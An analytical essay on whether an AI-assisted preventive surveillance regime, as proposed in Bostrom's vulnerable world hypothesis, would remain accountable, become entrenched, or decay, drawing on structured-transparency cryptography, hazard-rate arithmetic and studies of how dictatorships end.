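# Would an AI-enabled preventive surveillance regime stay stable or decay?

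## What preventive surveillance is and what it would mean for it to last

A preventive surveillance regime is a system that monitors people to stop acts of mass destruction before they happen, together with the institutions that run it. No such regime exists. Police and intelligence services stop some plots and miss others, and a society can tolerate the misses because it survives an ordinary murder or bombing. Some writers on catastrophic risk think that technology could change this. If a few people could one day kill millions with cheap and common materials, stopping most attacks would no longer be enough. Governments might then want to monitor people closely enough to stop nearly all attacks, perhaps worldwide and with AI doing most of the monitoring.

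What would happen to such a system over decades and centuries is a more factual question than whether anyone should build it, which is a matter for ethics and politics. But the facts are hard to find. Answering the question first requires some definitions and a little arithmetic.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Discussions of preventive surveillance usually start with *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default wrecks any civilization that discovers it.

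The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly the world's present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, states have no reliable way to solve the hardest problems between them, and people have a wide range of motives. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a drop in world GDP of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

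Watching individuals is a response to what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a state of technology in which individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. As an example, he imagines a history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Neither secrecy nor confiscation would have worked, because other physicists would have made the same discovery and glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Bostrom considers it luck that a real nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

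The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to make and still count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and this might not be a Type-1 vulnerability. A pathogen that took the same people just as long to make would qualify if a single release could kill billions.

Bostrom calls the small share of people who would cause mass destruction if they could, even at great cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion, though this figure is a guess.

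Deterrence does little against people who are ready to die, because the threat of punishment works only on someone who weighs the penalty against the gain. Even certain capture would not stop them, since it would come after the act.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether an attack with a given technology would require one person, ten or a thousand, and halving the residual makes a difference only if the required number falls between the old total and the new one. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, the chance of that is about 10 percent for a range of three orders and 5 percent for a range of six, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude.

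The residual may not be fixed, however. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues that totalitarian rule produces people who want to see civilization destroyed. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. It could create a vicious circle in which tighter surveillance drifts toward totalitarianism, radicalizes more people and so increases the danger it was meant to reduce. A novel and the literature on totalitarian ideology support this mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be. By Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the residual would add little to the risk in a world without preventive surveillance. It would matter more under a surveillance system that misses a fixed share of attackers, because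 twice as many would get through.

Bostrom finds that none of the milder remedies (censorship, control of materials, more caution in research) works in general, though several would help in particular cases. That leaves preventive policing for a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning the capacity to stop, with very high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. Where a single release could kill billions, every state would have to take part.

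Not everyone accepts that the world is vulnerable in this way. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. Nielsen still takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously, but sees the surveillance proposal as an extreme measure, best considered only when the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is close.

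The disagreement affects how long a regime would have to last. Bostrom notes that vulnerabilities can close as well as open. One closes when someone develops an affordable defense, or when people lose the ability to make the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently. A preventive surveillance regime could therefore have to last twenty years, or forever.

### The High-tech Panopticon

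Bostrom sketches one version of such a system, the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any cell unseen. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. (The Orwellian name is deliberate.) The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a monitoring station, where a human officer watches and listens.

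The officer can then speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police may arrest the few who refuse to stop after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them. AI tools and human overseers monitor the officers to prevent abuse.

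Bostrom offers these details only as illustration and suggests alternatives. In one, the system sends an anonymized feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it deserves a closer look. In a more limited version, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags.

Bostrom also supposes, for illustration, that falling prices might bring the cost of monitoring one person to around US$140 a year. He calculates that monitoring everyone would then cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. For eight billion people, that is about US$1.1 trillion a year. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But the US$140 is not an engineering estimate, and it covers running a system that works as intended.

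Societies might drift into such a system as monitoring becomes cheap and convenient, or a frightening discovery might push governments into a crash program. A crash program could come too late, because building the system would take years and the warning might be only days or even hours if, say, a blogger worked out how to misuse a newly published laboratory result. Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and keeping it on standby, used far below its full extent until the need arises.

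Bostrom grants that keeping surveillance on standby carries its own danger, "turnkey totalitarianism". The paper quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on home cameras that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Even if officials respected the rule for many years, the cameras would be hard to dismantle and a powerful tool for anyone who later chose to abuse them. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times could forestall a worse one begun in a panic, and that "structured transparency", which requires several independent parties to consent to sensitive steps, might make abuse harder. Standby also makes durability difficult to judge, because equipment could sit unused for fifty years without anyone knowing whether it would work when needed.

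This is not quite a recommendation, though people often take it for one. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an account of a 2019 talk in the student newspaper Cherwell, reports that Bostrom said the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and conceded that the downsides were huge. The paper presents a reason in favor of such capacities, whose strength depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. It leaves the overall verdict open and says almost nothing about the drawbacks, on the ground that they are already well known. It mentions only in passing how such a system would change over time.

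### What could last, and what could fail

Whether a preventive surveillance regime lasts depends on which part of it is meant: the capacity to prevent attacks, the people who rule by means of it, or the limits on those people. Each can outlast the others. A government that loses an election might hand its successor a working network with the limits intact. A faction inside the security service might seize control, keep every sensor running and remove the limits on its power. Or the same rulers might stay for decades while the capacity decays, because tags break, officers stop reading alerts and nobody dares to report it. This decay could look like success for a long time, because serious attempts at mass destruction may be rare anyway. A decade without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the system works.

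The three parts do affect each other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance among the developments that could help those in power lock in their views, and adds that it could also help catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup. Software that can find five people making a pathogen in a garage can probably also find five officers planning to remove a president, and five citizens planning a lawful campaign would be little harder to find.

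Bostrom warns that if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured a world government, the incumbents might never allow anyone to try an alternative. But he also thinks a world government would be further removed from the public than national governments are, and might be more prone to bureaucratic sclerosis.

With these distinctions, three outcomes can be defined.

Accountable persistence means that the system keeps preventing attacks, stays within its stated purpose, and remains open to outside scrutiny, and that people who do not run it can correct it or shut it down. The rulers may change many times while the system lasts.

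Entrenchment means that nobody can any longer remove those who control the system or make them change it. It is most likely to happen through capture, in which a person or group takes over the system for their own ends. A captured system is not necessarily entrenched, because others might still be able to remove whoever took it over.

Decay is a gradual loss of the ability, funding, support or will to do the job, and collapse is the sudden end of the system or of the government behind it. Either leaves people unprotected if the vulnerability still exists.

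A regime can pass through more than one of these. A captured system may decay later, and a government may rebuild one that has lapsed.

### Hazard rates

The standard way to put a number on a claim that a regime would last "for centuries" is the hazard rate, the chance per year that something still in existence ends in that year. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to software agents working on long tasks. One of its reasons also applies to institutions, namely that a long run consists of many steps, any of which could be the last. For a surveillance regime, the steps would be changes of leadership, budget rounds, scandals, wars and replacements of equipment.

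At a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, half of such systems are gone in about 34 years, and only 13 percent are left after a century. Each system has an 80 percent chance of lasting about 11 years. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, the rate would have to be about 0.01 percent a year, roughly 200 times lower.

The rate need not stay constant. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a "lock-in escape velocity," in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, then for 40, and so on. Whether the regime could last forever depends on how fast the yearly hazard falls. Suppose it is 2 percent for the first 10 years. If it halves each time the period doubles, the regime has about an 82 percent chance of surviving each period and will eventually end. If it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, the hazard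 adds up to a finite total, and the regime has about a two-in-three chance of never ending.

Hazards can also grow. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilization in which many actors hold a technology that could end it, each with a small chance of using it. In one version of the model, the civilization's median lifetime is 600 years if the number of actors is fixed, but about 190 years if that number grows by 1 percent a year. The model does not include surveillance, but a regime that had to hold back such a growing threat would face more potential attackers every year and would become less effective unless it kept improving.

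A regime can end in more than one way. Suppose, as an invented example, that an accountable system has a 1 percent chance each year of being captured and a 1 percent chance of lapsing, so about 2 percent of such systems stop being accountable each year. After 50 years, a system has a 36 percent chance of still being accountable, a 32 percent chance of having been captured, and a 32 percent chance of having lapsed.

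The later outcome depends almost entirely on whether the system can recover. Suppose a reversible failure has a 10 percent chance each year of being corrected, which returns the system to accountable operation. The table shows the results after 200 years, with the same two failure rates throughout.

| Which failure can be reversed | Still or again accountable | Captured | Lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
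| Neither | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Lapse only | 15% | 84% | 2% |
| Capture only | 15% | 2% | 84% |
| Both | 83% | 8% | 8% |

In every row, capture and lapse are equally likely in any given year of accountable operation. If a lapsed system can restart but nobody can dislodge a captor, each restart exposes the system to capture again, and nearly every history eventually ends in capture. If people can overthrow captors but cannot recover from a lapse, nearly every history ends in lapse instead. If both failures can be repaired, the share of time the system is accountable settles at about five-sixths and does not decline further.

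So someone who expects permanent rule and someone who expects decay could agree on every yearly risk and disagree only about which failure is final. A capture is reversible as long as people outside the system can still remove those who run it, and good surveillance is well suited to taking that ability away. A lapse is reversible if nothing terrible happens before the system is repaired. The ten-year average repair time in the example may be far too slow, because in Bostrom's case of the five-person team and the pathogen, an unprotected civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. If a vaccine or some other defense had already removed the vulnerability, a lapse would do no such harm, and it would be right to shut the system down.

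## The case that it could be kept accountable

A monitoring system could find a bomb-maker without showing anyone the private lives of everybody else, and its builders could prevent any single person or agency from using it alone. If both safeguards work, a government could keep the power to prevent attacks with little ability to abuse that power.

Garfinkel (2018), in *The Future of Surveillance*, illustrates the argument with a police officer and a bag that might hold a bomb. Without a dog, the officer can either open the bag and see everything in it or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a perfectly accurate bomb-sniffing dog, the officer learns whether the bag holds a bomb without seeing its other contents. The owner can also watch the dog and hear whether it barks, so the police would find it hard to lie about the result.

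Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks software could screen data much as a sniffer dog screens bags, checking recordings and blurring faces before any human looks. Outsiders can inspect its code and measure its error rate, which is hardly feasible for one officer's judgment. Software is also unlikely to misuse data for personal reasons. Employees of the US National Security Agency spied on former lovers often enough that they had a name for it, LOVEINT. Garfinkel grants that privacy and security still conflict, but thinks people spend too much effort arguing over how much of one to give up for the other, and too little on technology that would reduce the conflict.

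### Structured transparency

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, named this approach structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as enforcing rules, set in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. The secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the total without learning how their neighbors voted.

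Three problems make such rules hard to enforce. Anyone who receives information can copy it. Information also comes in bundles, so a video that shows a suspect in a shop also shows everyone else there. And an overseer who checks for misuse usually has to see the data, and so could misuse it too. Trask and colleagues call this last problem the recursive oversight problem. They think cryptography can help a great deal with bundling and oversight, but that nobody can truly solve copying.

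### From camera to arrest

No government runs a preventive surveillance regime of this kind, but the published proposals fit together roughly as follows. Suppose everyone wears a camera, as in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, and one camera films a man growing a dangerous pathogen in his garage.

The device encrypts the video before sending it, so the servers hold only scrambled data, which the screening software must still be able to analyze. One method is secure multiparty computation, in which several computers each receive a meaningless-looking fragment of the data, calculate jointly, and reveal only the answer. In some versions, a single honest participant can keep the data hidden from the rest. Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets one computer calculate on data while it stays encrypted, but needs heavy computation even for simple tasks.

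In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler proposes that AI systems inside a sealed environment could follow any clue but report only specific indicators of a threat. The software would look for signs of a short list of acts that nearly everyone condemns. For almost everyone, on almost every day, it would report nothing.

When the software finds a match, it releases as little as possible. Garfinkel gives the example of someone who has robbed several banks. Police might traditionally collect the records of every phone near each bank, tens of thousands of them, and look for a number that appears near every bank. With a cryptographic search, they would receive only the numbers common to all the lists, perhaps one or two. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, tested such protocols and concluded that agencies could get useful information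 about unknown targets while innocent people's data stayed private. Drexler would also give investigators a limited "query budget", so they could pursue cases but not search the whole population.

In the garage case, the officers would at first see an anonymized extract. Several independent parties, each holding part of a cryptographic key, would have to agree before the officers could learn the man's name or watch the live feed.

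Every request and approval goes into a log. Each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of everything before it, so anyone who has kept a later fingerprint can detect a change to an earlier entry. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system for secret surveillance orders in US federal courts. For each order, judges, police and companies would publish sealed commitments that they could not alter later, and prove that their actions matched them. Fetzer, Klooss and colleagues (2023) address a related problem, that whoever holds a backdoor can use it undetected. In their design, several parties share access, each key works for only one user and a short time, and every use leaves a trace for auditors without alerting the target.

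Finally, outsiders check that the agency follows its own rules. Agencies often keep these rules secret because, they say, criminals who knew them could evade them. Garfinkel proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. An agency could show that it was still applying the procedure the public had approved, and that the procedure had formal properties such as fairness, without publishing the procedure's details. Auditors could also test for abuse without reading the underlying data, and Trask and colleagues hope this would avoid the recursive oversight problem.

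These proofs cover only the computation, so they can show that the approved program ran on the data it received, but not that nobody installed a second microphone. Bostrom mentions in a note that even a system that works as intended might inspire other systems that lack its democratic safeguards. In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols* (2017), Feigenbaum and Ford defend such designs only when combined with sound policy and the rule of law.

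### What exists so far

Some of these parts work at very large scale. Billions of people use end-to-end encrypted messaging. Since 2018, Chrome and Safari have required the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to be recorded in tamper-evident public logs. The US Census Bureau added calibrated statistical noise to its 2020 results to prevent anyone from identifying individuals from them.

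The parts closest to surveillance have been tried only on a much smaller scale. Researchers in Estonia built a system that compares companies' encrypted financial records and reveals only the discrepancies that suggest tax fraud. In 2018 Garfinkel believed that the Estonian government had used it. Such records are also far easier to compare than video. If every person on Earth wore a camera that sent one megabit per second, a low rate for video, the system would take in about a million gigabytes every second. No existing system comes close to running a modern AI model on that much data while keeping the data hidden from everyone. A designer might instead use secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that process readable data out of the operator's sight. These are much faster, but everyone then has to trust the chip and its maker.

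In *Security Is Not Enough*, Monteiro (2026), a legal scholar at Yale, still described protocols for lawful surveillance as an active research agenda in early 2026. Monteiro adds that even if engineers gave governments access to encrypted data without making anyone's data less secure, people could still object to that access.

### Seven keyholders

Shared approval is the part of the design that most directly limits power. Suppose seven parties hold keys and at least five must agree before the system reveals someone's identity, so any three can block a request. The parties might include a court, a legislative committee, a privacy regulator, a civil liberties group and a foreign government.

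A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 can split a decryption key among several parties so that at least five must cooperate to recover it. The system picks a random fourth-degree polynomial whose value at zero is the key, and gives each party a different point on the curve. Five points determine the curve, so any five parties can recover the key. Four points are compatible with every possible key, so four parties together learn nothing about it. In a refinement, each party does its share of the decryption separately, so nobody ever assembles a complete key that someone could copy.

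If each party is corrupt with an independent probability of 10 percent, the chance of at least five corrupt votes is

21(0.1)⁵(0.9)² + 7(0.1)⁶(0.9) + (0.1)⁷ ≈ 0.00018,

or about 0.02 percent. A single official with the same 10 percent chance of being corrupt would be more than 500 times as dangerous.

Requiring five votes protects against misuse, but it can also block justified requests. If each party wrongly refuses a justified request with a probability of 10 percent, the three refusals needed to block it will occur about 2.6 percent of the time. That rate might be acceptable for an ordinary police search, but it is high for preventing mass destruction. Over 27 genuine plots, the chance that refusals would block action against at least one is about half. The parties could vote again if there were time. Requiring four votes instead of five would cut the chance of a wrongful block to 0.27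 percent but raise the chance of misuse to the same figure.

The figure of 0.02 percent also depends heavily on the parties being independent. Suppose one government appoints several of them, or can threaten their budgets or families, so that they vote as it wishes. The government has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, and so does each party outside its control. Individually, the parties are exactly as trustworthy as before.

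| Parties that the government controls | Chance of misuse if the government is corrupt | Overall chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.86% | 0.09% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 10% |

If the government controls three parties, it is still two votes short, but the overall risk is already about 30 times higher. If it controls five, the other two make no difference.

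Parties can also fail together without anyone controlling them. If a terrorist attack frightened all seven so much that each had a 50 percent chance of approving an abusive request, the request would pass 23 percent of the time. Appointing them separately would help little, because all seven would have seen the same attack. Parties in different countries might react less alike, but they would also be slower to approve justified requests.

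### Building it early

Bostrom writes that, with these safeguards, there might be "no fundamental barrier" to a surveillance system that does its official job very well and is also "somewhat resistant" to subversion. He treats the chance of achieving this in practice as a separate question, and notes that design flaws might appear only after the system has run normally for a while.

His argument for starting early doesn't require perfect safeguards, because it compares a careful system with the one governments would otherwise build in a panic. He imagines that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. A government with that support would be unlikely to wait for cryptographers to develop safeguards. An existing system with logs and keyholders might meet the demand for safety and make a cruder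 one unnecessary. So a well-intentioned project could carry a significant risk of totalitarianism and still lower the total risk.

Building a surveillance system early could prevent a crisis from producing a hastily built one. If the early system fully replaces the hasty one, it lowers the risk of oppression when it is less likely to turn oppressive than the hasty system would have been to both get built and turn oppressive. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a crisis would produce a hasty system in the next century, and a 50 percent chance that this system would turn oppressive. Multiplying the two gives 15 percent, so the early system's risk has to stay below that over the same century. This is demanding, because a yearly risk of only 0.2 percent adds up to 18 percent in a hundred years, and the early system carries this risk even if the crisis never comes.

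Bostrom's second reply is that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for the protection. That reply depends on how likely a Type-1 vulnerability is. His first reply does too, since the crisis he has in mind would probably come from such a vulnerability.

The strongest objection is a passage about home cameras that Bostrom's own paper quotes from Julian Sanchez. Sanchez wrote it in June 2013, just after the public learned that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two fellow writers at the libertarian Cato Institute had defended the program, arguing in part that critics could not point to any abuse. Sanchez disputed that claim, but he also thought the test should be whether such a system shifted too much power to the government, even if nobody was misusing it yet. He argued that after years of lawful use, the cameras would still be hard to remove and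 "too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands.

Sanchez lists panic, malice and misguided confidence in one's own judgment as reasons someone might turn such a system on the public. Shared approval works best against malice confined to a few people. It works less well against panic and misguided confidence, since seven honest parties can share a fear or a conviction.

Cryptography answers part of the objection. It protects old recordings well, because a new ruler who seized the servers would find encrypted data and would still need five keyholders to read it. Future recordings are less secure, because whoever controls the software updates can make every camera encrypt for a different key. The designers could require five keyholders to sign each update, but a ruler who controlled the factories could replace the devices.

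Sanchez had earlier stressed how much physical arrangements matter. *Architecture Matters* (2010), in Cato Unbound, quotes an employee of a company that had given police a cheap and easy tool and who now expected "millions and millions of requests". *Rules and Architectures* (2014), also in Cato Unbound, discusses a disclosure by the phone company Vodafone that governments in six countries demanded direct access to its network. Where the company has to set up each wiretap, its staff will notice if the number suddenly rises. With direct access, a government can expand its surveillance enormously without anyone outside seeing it. Keyholders and query budgets restore this kind of outside check, so Sanchez's point about architecture supports structured transparency as well as counting against the cameras. But a government that can order a phone company to give it direct access might be able to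 order a keyholder to do the same.

### Keeping the list short

All of this assumes that the system looks only for a few terrible acts. If the list of acts grew to include tax evasion or insulting the president, the system would be oppressive even if the encryption, approvals and logs all worked perfectly. Trask and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their tools enforce whatever flow of information the designers choose, so one must always ask "ideal for whom?"

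Bostrom's test for the list is disapproval by a very large majority, and he mentions acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly disfavor. This excludes most political disputes, but it could leave small minorities unprotected. One percent of eight billion people is 80 million, about ten thousand times his guess of 8,000 for the apocalyptic residual. Many religious and sexual minorities have fewer than 80 million members, and if nearly everyone else despises such a group, its ordinary practices could qualify for the list. Bostrom recognizes that surveillance could help an intolerant majority impose its views. The list would therefore need a second condition, such as a minimum number of likely deaths.

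There would also be steady pressure to expand the list of things the system looks for. Bostrom thinks savings on crime might pay for the system, but those savings would come only if the list included ordinary crimes. US foreign intelligence law shows how hard it is to keep such crimes off. Sanchez points out that the law lets agencies keep and share evidence of crimes unrelated to intelligence. In one case he cites, *United States v. Isa*, the FBI had bugged the home of a terrorism suspect and recorded the man and his wife killing their daughter. Few people would want investigators to ignore such a recording. A preventive surveillance regime would come across similar cases every day, and each would be a good argument for another exception.

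Apple ran into this problem with a much smaller list. In 2021 it announced software that would check photos on customers' phones, before upload, against fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would learn nothing about an account until about 30 photos matched. It would use only fingerprints that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had supplied, so that no one government could add its own. Critics replied that governments could order Apple to search for other things. Apple dropped the plan in 2022 and conceded in a letter the next year that scanning for one type of content could open the door to bulk surveillance.

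Apple's software could recognize only copies of known images, but a system that has to spot a new weapon in a garage needs something closer to a general understanding of what people do. A general-purpose AI that watches for pathogens might need only a new line of instructions to watch for pamphlets, whereas handlers have to retrain a bomb-sniffing dog before it can find anything else.

So the rule for changing the list matters at least as much as the rule for opening a single file. Trask and colleagues call this part of the design "flow governance", which includes who has the authority to modify the system. One option is to require all seven keyholders to agree to any addition. If each has the same independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, all seven would be corrupt only one time in ten million. But if each also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, they would block more than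 half of justified additions. A public vote or a one-year waiting period would make hasty additions even harder.

But some additions to the list can't wait. If a new weapon came with only hours of warning, a list that nobody could change quickly would leave out the kind of threat it was meant to cover. The designers would need an emergency procedure, perhaps one in which five keyholders could add an item for 30 days and only a public vote could extend it. That would limit the damage from a single bad decision, as long as the vote remained free and the same five keyholders could not keep renewing the emergency.

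## The case that it would become permanent

If the keyholders kept renewing the emergency, somebody would have to stop them. The best-known tyrannies of the twentieth century ended within a lifetime, which suggests that a captured surveillance system would end too. Some writers doubt this because they think those tyrannies fell for reasons that a world government or advanced AI could remove.

### How totalitarian states ended

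In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or by accident. He uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human behavior through an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media and the economy. Ordinary authoritarian governments, which demand less of people, have often lasted.

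Nazi Germany lasted twelve years and fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks a less aggressive foreign policy would have kept him in power for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their countries changed only under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers and killed far fewer people. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farming become private in practice. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms started out moderate but grew until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

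Caplan rejects the idea that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because they were unworkable. Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. More ruthless colleagues could have kept them out of power. For example, the Politburo could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

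Caplan thinks the leaders lost conviction largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves that people abroad were richer and happier. A government could shield its future leaders from foreign ideas by cutting off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then fall behind its rivals until foreign powers could remove it at little risk.

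A world government would not face this choice. Its officials would have no better-run country to visit, and no rival could overtake it, so it could stagnate safely. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than those of the twentieth century, as long as none of them liberalized.

This argument rests on very few cases, and Caplan counts the whole collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one. Even in a world without foreign countries, people could compare their lives with those in old films and books, unless the government destroyed them. But the government could dismiss the distant past more easily than a prosperous country across the border.

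Caplan had something close to preventive surveillance in mind. The chapter quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who imagined international inspectors searching home freezers for anthrax and asked in 2000 whether people would rather give up sovereignty over their freezers or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking, and fears that exaggerated warnings of doom could justify a world government that later turned totalitarian. But Caplan would accept a small probability of totalitarianism as the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without decisive action.

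Yet Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government could keep the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to the government was officials who had privately stopped believing in the system, and cameras are poor at finding them. Caplan worries more about brain scans that reveal private doubts, genetic tests for party members, and drugs that keep leaders from aging. An AI system that had followed an official's conversations for thirty years might reveal some of the same doubts as a brain scan, so the distinction between surveillance and mind reading may be less clear than it seemed when Caplan wrote in 2008.

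### Five percent

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. He also gives estimates conditional on other events.

| If this happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents control its use | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
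| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that these figures involve guesswork, but together they imply a probability, not stated in the chapter, that the world ends up as one country. Let *p* be that probability, and suppose that every other outcome carries the 0.1 percent risk. Then 0.25*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*) = 0.05, so *p* is about 20 percent. If a world with only a few countries is riskier than 0.1 percent, *p* must be lower. The 5 percent is therefore low largely because Caplan doubts that a single world government will form.

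Caplan's 25 percent estimate is therefore the starting point for a worldwide preventive surveillance regime run by one government. If independent countries ran the regime under a treaty, his 0.1 percent estimate would be closer, because officials in a badly governed country could still see better-governed ones. By Caplan's numbers, uniting countries under one government matters far more than surveillance does.

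Caplan's estimate also covers only some forms of entrenchment. It excludes merely authoritarian rulers and any world government that lasts less than a thousand years, so someone who accepted all of his figures could still think entrenchment considerably more likely than 5 percent.

### When rulers die

If succession is the weak point, a ruler who never aged would be much harder to remove. In 2018, some 65 years after Stalin's death, Caplan put the chance that an unaging Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80 percent, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours. That estimate implies about a 0.34 percent chance of losing power each year. Even at that rate, such a ruler would have only a 3 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

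Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagreed in a later 80,000 Hours interview. He had fitted a statistical model to a database of political leaders to estimate how age affects their yearly risk of losing power. Authoritarian rulers stayed in power for about 12 years on average, and would have stayed about four years longer without aging. Their risk of losing power is high at first, falls as they get rid of rivals, and then slowly rises, partly because of age. Sandberg found that few dictators die of natural causes and that most are overthrown by the people around them.

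A permanent regime would need only one ruler whom nobody can remove, and an average across all rulers is a poor guide to such a rare case. Death accounts for a larger share of exits among rulers who have already lasted a long time. In *After Putin*, the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) studied authoritarian leaders, other than monarchs, who were in power between 1992 and 2019. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31 percent of exits were deaths in office, 24 percent came through revolts and 10 percent through coups. Among those who were also at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands, half died in office. If the other risks stayed constant, ending death from natural causes would double such a leader's expected remaining time in power.

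Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Medical progress is one of three explanations Nyrup examines.

A regime can also survive its ruler. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, concluded that a death in office, unlike most changes of leader, rarely leads to a change of regime. They studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office from 1946 to 2012, and summarized the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die*. The regime was still in place a year later in 87 percent of cases and five years later in 76 percent. When leaders left in other ways, such as through coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 percent.

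Part of that gap reflects the state of the regime beforehand, since coups and revolts tend to strike governments already in trouble. When a ruler dies in office, the surviving officials are people who chose to support the ruler, and they can protect their privileges by agreeing quickly on a successor. Strong parties and other institutions help them agree. Only 6 percent of regimes with such institutions collapsed when the leader died, compared with 22 percent of regimes in which power was highly concentrated in the leader.

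These results concern a different kind of survival from the one Caplan discusses, so they contradict him less than they seem to. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz ask whether the same group stays in power under the same rules. The Soviet and Chinese regimes both survived by that test, since their Communist parties kept power after Stalin and Mao. Caplan asks whether the next leader is equally brutal, and the later study partly supports him on this. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader leaves, most of all after a long personal rule. They suggest that repression may just be returning to its normal level, because it usually grows toward the end of such a rule. Democracy followed within a year in only 24 percent of cases where the leader had ruled for 20 years or more.

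This suggests that if someone captured a surveillance system and later died, the people who took it over would probably be somewhat gentler. That would improve life for the people under surveillance, but the system could remain entrenched.

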